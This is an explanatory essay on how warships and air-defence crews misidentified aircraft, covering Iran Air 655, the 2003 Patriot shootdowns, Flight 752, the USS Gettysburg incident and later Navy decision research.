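No automated alarm declared the airliner hostile. The Department of Defense report describes one automatic rule for labelling a track "assumed enemy", which applied to objects above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Aegis marked the airliner as "tactically significant" at 06:48, but that was not a judgment about its intentions. A person attached the "assumed enemy" label, because standing orders required it for every track that came from Iran. The crew had set alerts for any aircraft approaching within certain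 distances. The airliner flew through one of those bands, yet the tapes show no target triggered an alert, and Fogarty does not explain why.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information that the ship's computers generated.

### A military code from another aircraft

The identification supervisor made the first serious error while using a separate device to query the airliner's transponder. When he selected an aircraft on his screen, the device queried the aircraft's position at that moment and did not follow it as it moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the device continued to query the airport.

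Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably replied in Mode II with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor thought this reply came from the airliner, but the main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II code for the airliner. Nobody has established which aircraft replied, though the Department of Defense report suggests an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport.

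The supervisor had also looked for the flight in the airline schedule and found no match. Cox blames this partly on the dark room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure.

Several people in the combat information centre also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported F-14s. The man on duty there denied it, and the investigators could not settle the matter. Two separate sources would have seemed to the crew to agree, but one was a reply from the wrong aircraft and the other report may never have been made.

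The error spread once a colleague had put the label "F-14" on the large screen, where everyone could see it. The air-warfare adviser told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the *Vincennes* intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less approved this but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His headquarters had no usable live data from the ship's radar, so he could rely only on what the *Vincennes* had told him, and his approval did not independently confirm the identification.

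### Radio challenges without an answer

The *Vincennes* began warning the aircraft at 06:49. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one, while Cox counts seven and three. The pilot answered none of the warnings, and the crew treated his silence as a sign of hostile intent.

The silence was weak evidence, particularly on the military frequency. An arrival briefing had told American crews that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft" on that frequency. Crews also had little experience of how airline pilots reacted to warnings. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, only two of them to commercial aircraft, according to the Department of Defense report.

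Even a pilot who was listening might not have known the messages were for him, because the crew addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the international distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the failure to monitor the frequency "significantly negligent". An American warship could not easily call the controllers instead, because it kept its one suitable radio on the distress frequency and changing the setting could take an hour.

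The crew of the *Sides* sent the last challenge on the international frequency, less than a minute and a half before the missiles hit. They included the Mode III code that their equipment was receiving, which would have given the pilot a much better chance of recognising that the challenge was meant for him.

Rogers also ordered his crew to aim a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which usually makes a military pilot react. An operator pressed the button repeatedly, but another officer had not completed the authorisation. The system assigned a radar to the aircraft only after Rogers had turned the firing key. Even if the radar had been aimed earlier, a lack of reaction would not have distinguished an airline pilot from a determined attacker, because airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such a radar.

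### From climbing to descending

Rogers heard correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, some 20 seconds before he turned the key. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports about aircraft over an internal voice circuit, then announced that it was descending. He repeated his reports at every gap in the conversation because he feared that the gun battle was distracting the senior officers, and towards the end he was shouting. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his review for the Department of Defense that the petty officer's own console would have been showing "an exact opposite profile".

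The air-warfare adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people before and considered them reliable. This was the reverse of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

Other crew members had been reading the altitude correctly. The ship's radio warnings gave it as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 06:52. Anyone who had listened to the whole series would have known the aircraft was climbing. But the man who transmitted the warnings and the man who reported the descent had different tasks, and nobody compared what they were saying.

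Fogarty suggested that the error might have arisen because the coordinator read out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or because he confused the two numbers on his display. According to Crist's review, the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which fits both explanations because it is exactly the rate someone would get by mistaking 11, 10 and 9 miles for 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

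### The USS Sides

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard the *Vincennes* report an F-14. He had his crew send the aircraft a warning and direct a missile radar at it, but it did not react to either. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane farther west.

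One sailor aboard the *Sides* judged the track to be a regular Iranian flight that American crews called the "Haj" flight. He and a colleague said they had reported this to the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft in the ship's combat information centre.

Carlson did not tell the *Vincennes* that he disagreed. According to Cox, he had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but assumed that Rogers had a better picture from his more advanced radar. It was reasonable to trust the equipment, and Aegis did have excellent data, but Carlson wrongly assumed that the people using it must have reached a better conclusion.

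The Department of Defense report gives a slightly different account of Carlson's reasoning. It records that he judged the aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, it emitted no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and there was precedent for such flights. The F-14's abilities would have mattered only if he thought the aircraft might be one, so he may have been less certain that it was an airliner than later accounts suggest.

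Rogers had also just taken tactical command of the *Sides*. Carlson would have had to contradict a superior who had better equipment and was fighting a battle, and he had perhaps two minutes to do it. Even a report that the aircraft was climbing would have given Rogers a second radar reading to compare with the shouted reports of a descent.

### Fogarty's explanation: scenario fulfilment

The crew's testimony differed so sharply from the tapes that Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps for help. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. They considered whether stress had affected the crew's ability to see and report what was on their screens. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who already expect an attack interpret ambiguous or contrary data to fit it.

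According to this explanation, the coordinator became convinced that the track was an F-14 when he heard about the military code. He expected that an F-14 flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings would be attacking, and that an attacking aircraft might well descend. He then unconsciously distorted what he saw to match what he expected. The Department of Defense report says only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". It also recommended further study of stress on such ships, and the Navy later began research on training crews to make quick decisions.

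The errors support this theory because they all made the aircraft look more dangerous. The crew thought it was descending when it was climbing, and flying faster than it was. Rogers's adviser thought it had veered towards the *Montgomery*, although it was holding a steady course. A crew that was merely tired and confused would probably also have made some mistakes that made it look less dangerous.

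The crew's reaction to a different suggestion is further evidence. At 06:51 an officer who had seen the aircraft climbing slowly jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare adviser that it was a possible commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else pursued the idea, although the altitude readings over the next minute would have supported it.

However, Crowe noted that the three other people who supported the report of a descent might not have reached that conclusion separately, because they shared a voice circuit on which one man was repeating it loudly. If he made a single mistake and repeated it, that could account for most of what they remembered. The investigators also found that one crewman's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

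Scenario fulfilment also cannot explain the first mistake. The military code was a real signal, and a calm operator with no expectations could have attributed it to the airliner if he had left the device on the same setting. The theory better explains why people kept the F-14 identification for the next four minutes, when the code did not reappear.

The *Stark*'s crew had made a similar mistake in the opposite direction. They expected a harmless Iraqi flight and did not notice when it turned towards them. Both cases support the idea that expectations affect how people read a screen, but the errors differed somewhat, since Moncrief's team overlooked a change of course while the *Vincennes*'s coordinator reported a descent that was not happening.

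### The reassigned track number

Another explanation concerns the ships' track numbers. The *Vincennes* first recorded the airliner as track 4474, and the *Sides* recorded it as 4131. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and when the *Vincennes*'s computer identified the two tracks as one aircraft, it kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

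In Cox's account, Rogers asked what track 4474 was doing. Someone looked it up and told him it was descending at 450 knots, but that information was for an American jet returning to its carrier.

Fogarty rejected a track mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the engagement. That finding does not rule out Cox's version, in which somebody used the airliner's old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. The Department of Defense report contains some evidence for this version. One operator on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots. The ship later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner's highest speed in the published timeline is 385 knots. Two crewmen also remembered a descent starting when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away, which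 was in the same minute.

The report's timeline does not record Rogers asking about 4474. That track also disappeared from the *Vincennes*'s system about 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, before the coordinator began his repeated reports of a descent. The old number may therefore have first suggested that the aircraft was fast and descending, but nobody could have read the later figures from that track. The number also played no part in the F-14 identification, because the supervisor reported the military code before the *Manchester* began to use the number.

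### Screens that did not show the trend

The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, an officer had to look down at a small panel of text on his own console. The panel gave only a number, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, he had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

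Crist thought that a quick look at the console would have corrected the air-warfare adviser at once, but this is true only if the adviser remembered an earlier altitude to compare with the new one. Still, the console would have shown an altitude above 12,000 feet, which was hard to reconcile with an aircraft supposedly descending from 11,000.

Other features of the equipment made mistakes more likely. One screen showed the air route as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Rogers considered it unusual that the airliner was three or four miles from the centre, which was well inside the route. The query device did not follow a moving aircraft. The internal voice circuit was so busy that its quality deteriorated and the crew had to switch between two channels.

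The Department of Defense report recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the query device follow the selected track. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These recommendations are a strong argument that the design contributed to the disaster, even though Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as intended.

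Poor design explains the misattributed code very well but the altitude error less well, because the *Sides*'s crew and several people on the *Vincennes* read the altitude correctly. The screens made the error easy to miss, but they did not show the aircraft descending.

Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved responsibility for the air picture to the adviser beside him, who also had to report to headquarters by radio. This left an inexperienced officer in the usual air-warfare post. During the final minute, that officer repeatedly pressed the "engage" button without selecting a weapon. Crist concluded that the arrangement had removed a second check on the information reaching Rogers.

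### An aggressive captain

Some officers on other ships blamed Rogers for getting into the situation. According to Cox, the *Vincennes* had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly for its technology and partly for the way Rogers handled it. He had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role. That morning he moved the ship 50 miles from its assigned station towards the strait, and the commander of the local destroyer squadron ordered him back. Rogers turned around again when his helicopter reported gunfire. Cox thinks the Iranians had probably fired only a short warning burst.

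The *Vincennes* then entered Iranian territorial waters, which Less did not know when he gave permission to fire on the boats. Crowe told a press conference that the ship had been in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong. He also held Iran mainly responsible on the grounds that the Iranians had started the gun battle. That claim looks weaker if the boats were leaving the helicopter alone after a warning.

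Rogers's conduct explains why the ship was fighting beneath an air route and why its captain had so little attention to spare. Film from a Navy camera team on board shows cheering and confusion among the crew, which suggests the atmosphere made careful work harder. But Rogers's aggressiveness did not cause the military code on the supervisor's display or the coordinator's report of a descent.

He also showed some restraint towards the aircraft. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The delay gave the crew more than a minute to correct the identification, but they made another error instead.

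Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, and the Navy disciplined nobody. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. After the attack on the *Stark*, by contrast, the Navy had ended the careers of the captain and the officer who had waited. A captain who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that failing to respond to a real attack would hurt his career more than acting on a false alarm.

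### Was it reasonable to fire?

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, has argued that it was reasonable for Rogers to infer an attack from the information he had. Rogers was already fighting Iranian forces, and his crew had told him that the aircraft was an F-14, had ignored repeated warnings, and was speeding up and descending towards him. If all of this had been true, an attack would have been a good explanation for it, so we can account for his decision without assuming any special flaw in his thinking.

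This is persuasive about Rogers but explains only the last step, not why his crew gave him false information or why nobody checked it. Carlson heard the same report of an F-14, yet he thought the aircraft was harmless. His position was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle. But he had also looked at its altitude and considered what an F-14 could do to a ship, and Rogers could have asked about both.

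The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive. He argued that even at its true altitude of about 13,000 feet, the aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles. The order of events partly supports both views. Rogers had proposed to fire before hearing of a descent, but he let his first deadline pass and fired only after hearing of one. He also had little room to wait, because his missiles became less effective inside ten miles and an Iranian aircraft might soon be able to launch its own. A report that the aircraft was still climbing would probably have been his best reason to wait, though it might not have been enough.

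Crowe made the same argument about the military code. In his endorsement of the Department of Defense report, he wrote that without the code the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted no differently. He was defending Rogers, who in his view had every right to be suspicious until someone proved the aircraft harmless, and he wrote that "the proof never came".

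If Crowe was right, the label was more dangerous than any of the misreadings. The crew applied it to every aircraft that took off from Iran, including scheduled airliners, and an airline pilot who did not hear the warnings had no way to remove it. The ship's computers contained good evidence that this aircraft was an airliner, but someone had to notice it and tell Rogers in time. In his review, Crist ordered a correction to the directive that had required the label.

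## Air-defence misidentifications since 2003

The computers aboard the *Vincennes* tracked Iran Air 655 correctly, but the crew misread them. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, by contrast, US Army Patriot missile crews believed equipment that showed enemy missiles that did not exist. They shot down a British Tornado bomber on 22 March and an American F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft.

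### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The US Army introduced the system in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War it has used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot air-defence system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the system can run in a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in an automatic mode, with a human only on the loop.

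Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft and a wrong classification is much more likely. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

The Army changed its mind about automatic operation because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

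### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. His flight path then met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions.

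The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen then displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, and they had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired.

The inquiry examined most of the evidence that might have corrected the crew.

| Possible check | Why it did not prevent the shootdown |
|---|---|
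| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault and did not reply |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1), which all coalition aircraft used | Nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio |
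| Knowledge of Iraq's weapons | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the crew had trained on generic threats |
| Waiting | The crew had trained to fire early; the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |

The Mode 1 codes might have made no difference. The inquiry thought the transponder had probably lost power, so it may not have been able to answer in any mode. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the Tornado's crew did not know about the fault and had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

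Waiting was therefore the battery's most useful check, but it was also the hardest to choose, because a real missile would probably have been aimed at the crew.

American and British investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry also blamed the rules themselves, the broad classification criteria, the crew's training and the planning of air routes.

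The British explanation is more complete, because a broken transponder was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises.

The first failures in this case were in equipment, on the aircraft and then in the battery's computer. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode. If it was, the crew had a minute to stop an automatic launch.

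### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check on each target before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot equipment reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired.

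The interceptor used its own seeker on the final approach to a target. The seeker detected one of the F/A-18s rather than a ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

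Two Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and similar software, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Interference or a flaw in the classification rules could have affected both.

Central Command did not explain how a jet could look like a much faster ballistic missile. Hawley's version avoids this problem, since a false track need not have resembled the jet. He had also read documents from the official inquiries. However, in an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's account. The cause of the track therefore remains uncertain.

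The two versions of the order are easier to reconcile. An order to make the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire, and a short official summary might well have described it as one.

The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. He thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation during the review that preceded the findings' release, 20 months after White's death.

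In both accounts, the error began with a misinterpretation of radar data, which Hawley attributes to the computer. The error then led to a shootdown because of a misunderstanding about the launchers. The commanders had added the standby step to give people more control, but it let an officer fire a missile by giving what sounded like a routine order.

### Why the crews trusted the classification

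Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that the developers had not fully fixed the problem and that the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot units encouraged soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Training was mostly routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in important posts. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

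Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at monitoring a system that is almost always right. They lose track of the situation while nothing is happening and need time to understand it again before they can intervene.

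Hawley attributed the shootdowns partly to automation bias. That explanation fits the organisation better than it fits the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew did make an IFF query, and they had little else to check without the missing codes and communications equipment. Hawley himself put most of the responsibility on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

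Crews also had good reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. A crew that hesitated over every track might have let one through.

Crews had trouble because they faced few real targets and many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If every flight had passed within range of every battery, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and a shootdown rate below one in a million would have been enough to produce the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. A system could therefore classify nearly every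 aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

The reliability of a classification also depended on its type. American batteries fired ten times at supposed ballistic missiles and were right nine times. They fired once at a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was actually the Tornado. One case is too few to calculate an error rate, but the British inquiry also found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. Crews who had been taught to trust the system as a whole had no basis for trusting some types of classification more than others.

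### Restrictions and redesign after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, withdrew permission for Patriot units to fire on their own authority, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get approval from another headquarters. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction greatly reduced the danger to friendly aircraft and greatly increased the risk of failing to stop a real attack, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

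Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that with this setting an operator must explicitly approve each engagement. It achieved what commanders had wanted from putting launchers on standby, without making a switch to "ready" equivalent to an order to fire.

The Army also began to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming experts. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human approval.

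### Flight 752: forty-three seconds near Tehran

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It expected the United States to strike back, so it moved mobile air-defence units into position around Tehran. One was an SA-15, an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps vehicle with its own radar and missiles.

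Four hours later, that unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Imam Khomeini International Airport. All 176 people aboard died. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs the sequence, using times from Iran's official reports that the Canadian team found no reason to doubt.

| Tehran time | Event |
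|---|---|
| 05:52 to 05:55 | Air traffic control asks for military clearance, and the flight receives permission to start its engines |
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator classifies it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report the target to his coordination centre, according to Iran, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like an explosion |
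| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner crashes |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, 20 of them after the operator tried to report. Hajizadeh may have meant the time the operator seemed to have left once he could not reach his superiors, but Hajizadeh also had an interest in making the decision sound impossible.

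#### The misaligned radar

An SA-15's radar measures directions relative to the vehicle, so the crew has to set the system with the direction of north. Iran's investigators found that someone had set it incorrectly. Their factual report of July 2020 gave the error as 107 degrees, according to DW, and their final report of March 2021 gave it as 105.

Tehran's airport lay to the south-east of the unit. A direction error of about 105 degrees made an aircraft taking off from there appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq and the expected American attack. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a cruise missile approaching the city.

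The error rotated the picture but would not have changed the height or speed shown for the aircraft. Iran's July 2020 report concluded that the operator could still have recognised an airliner, according to Rappler. Canadian investigators confirmed that the flight's climb, speed and course were normal.

However, the operator had been told to expect an attack. Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had warned every unit. No American missiles came, so those warnings were false alarms. Expecting an attack may have affected how the operator interpreted what he saw, as in the scenario fulfilment proposed for the *Vincennes* crew, but his display, unlike theirs, also showed false evidence of an attack.

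The failures began when a person set up the equipment incorrectly. The equipment then displayed a false direction, communication failed, and the operator misidentified the target.

#### The unanswered message

Iran's stated procedure required the operator to get permission from the coordination centre before firing. The centre had no record of a message from him. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming, thought an overload was possible, and could not confirm that the operator had sent a message.

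If Iran has described the procedure correctly, the operator was supposed to hold fire until he received permission. He fired without receiving an answer, so the launcher evidently could fire without outside approval. A setting like Patriot's Weapon Safe would not have stopped him, because it requires only the operator's own consent. A second person with an independent view of the airspace might have stopped him.

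Part of the military already had information that could have identified the aircraft. The military had taken over approving departures from the airport at about 4 a.m., and the request to clear Flight 752 had reached a joint civil and military centre 20 minutes before the operator detected the aircraft. Iran had introduced these clearances to protect airliners, but they could protect Flight 752 only if the air-defence unit also knew about the flight.

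#### What Iran and Canada disagree about

The Canadian government accepted much of Iran's sequence of events but rejected its explanation of who was responsible.

| Question | Iran | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What was the unit doing before the flight? | It moved at 04:54 and stayed on standby until 06:07 | It was probably operating for most of the night |
| Did the operator have permission to fire? | No | Nothing contradicts Iran on this |
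| How great was the risk to airliners? | Low, according to an assessment made that night | High, because of a badly flawed assessment |
| What mainly caused the shootdown? | A series of unexpected errors by the operator and his unit | Decisions by senior officials that made those errors possible and left them uncorrected |

The disagreement over whether the unit was on standby affects how much blame the operator's commanders deserve. Four airliners left the airport between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the unit was operating and misaligned during that time, each should have appeared to be flying in from the south-west. The operator would have had to ask for help with them, giving his commanders several chances to notice that something was wrong. If Iran's version is correct, he had been watching for only a few minutes when Flight 752 appeared, and it may have been the first departure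 he saw on the misaligned display.

Canada argues mainly that a unit is unlikely to have been left on standby during such a high alert. That is a reasonable inference, but Iran's version better explains why the unit fired at this aircraft and not at the four before it. If Canada is right, someone must have identified the earlier aircraft correctly without discovering the misalignment. A working link to the coordination centre could have made that possible, and the link's failure at 06:14 would then explain why Flight 752 was misidentified.

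The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called Iran's account plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iranian officials had also denied for three days that a missile was involved, and workers had bulldozed the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it. Canada had interests too, since 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking compensation. Some of Canada's evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

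Werfelman (2021), in *Mistaken Identity*, reports that the Iranian investigators faulted ineffective risk management as well as the operator, so Canada slightly overstated its criticism when it said that Iran's account focused entirely on the operator. But the investigators treated the operator's errors as something nobody could have anticipated. This is difficult to accept, because at 03:40 that morning the US Federal Aviation Administration had barred American airlines from the area, citing possible "miscalculation or misidentification". The notice did not go to Ukraine International Airlines.

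The simplest protection would have been to close the airspace to civil flights after Iran launched its own missiles. The radar would still have been misaligned and the operator still hasty, but there would have been no airliner to shoot down. Before Flight 752 left, 21 airliners had landed at the airport that morning and nine had taken off, while no American missile had arrived, so a track near the airport was very likely to be an airliner.

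### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg*, an American cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Nobody was killed or seriously injured.

The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had just carried out its first attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles "earlier than expected". The crew therefore had good reason to look for incoming missiles, but friendly jets from the USS *Harry S. Truman* were flying nearby.

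The Navy released its investigation a year later. Its summary, which Seawaves published, identified too little joint training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The same weakness had appeared in 1988, when the captain of the *Sides* kept his doubts to himself.

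The Navy also has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that forces may be about to fire on their own side. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The newspaper's account of the 152-page investigation describes failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training.

These findings make it hard to separate the first failure from the others. Faulty equipment may have given the crew a poorer picture than they should have had. But a news report republished by Ubirata Online quotes the investigators as concluding that the decisions to shoot were wrong given "the totality of information available" to the captain. It adds that he understood the situation poorly and that his team could not help him regain his understanding. On that evidence, the decisive failure was in how people combined and shared information, which is closer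 to the *Vincennes* shootdown than to the Patriot ones.

The cruiser's captain was less isolated than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, since he had a large staff and a carrier nearby. This support helped him little because the ships had seldom trained together and his own team did not correct him. The Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

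Earlier in the same campaign, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to Ubirata Online. The missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

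## Experiments on quick decisions and machine advice

In a simulator, experimenters can repeat something close to a shootdown with a different display or a better-trained crew, which investigators cannot do with the real event. They can also count how often people make a particular mistake. Since the *Vincennes* shootdown, experimenters have tested naval officers, professional pilots, cadets, students and thousands of members of the public.

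### Recognition-primed decisions and the Navy's displays

Gary Klein, the psychologist who defended Rogers's reasoning, based his theory of quick decisions on interviews with fire commanders. He found that they rarely compared several plans. Instead, they recognised a fire as a familiar type, which brought to mind what to watch for, what should happen next and an action that usually worked. They then imagined carrying out that action, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is quick because the commander considers one option at a time. He can also catch a mistake, because a fire that does not behave as expected is a sign that he has misjudged its type.

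The US Navy applied this theory in Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme it began after the *Vincennes* shootdown. Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. They gave teams air-defence scenarios, varied the workload and the ambiguity of the tracks, and recorded what each member did.

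The first tests used demanding peacekeeping scenarios in coastal waters. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that the equipment of the time served even experienced decision-makers poorly. This is evidence that inexperience alone does not explain mistakes in such conditions.

The researchers then designed a set of prototype displays to support recognition and explanation-based reasoning. In the latter, an officer who cannot match a situation to a familiar type constructs an account that fits the evidence. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, intended the system for any decision that had to be made quickly on ambiguous information. Such a display could help most after an officer has recognised the wrong pattern, because seeing the contrary evidence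 next to the evidence he has already accepted would give him a reason to reassess the situation.

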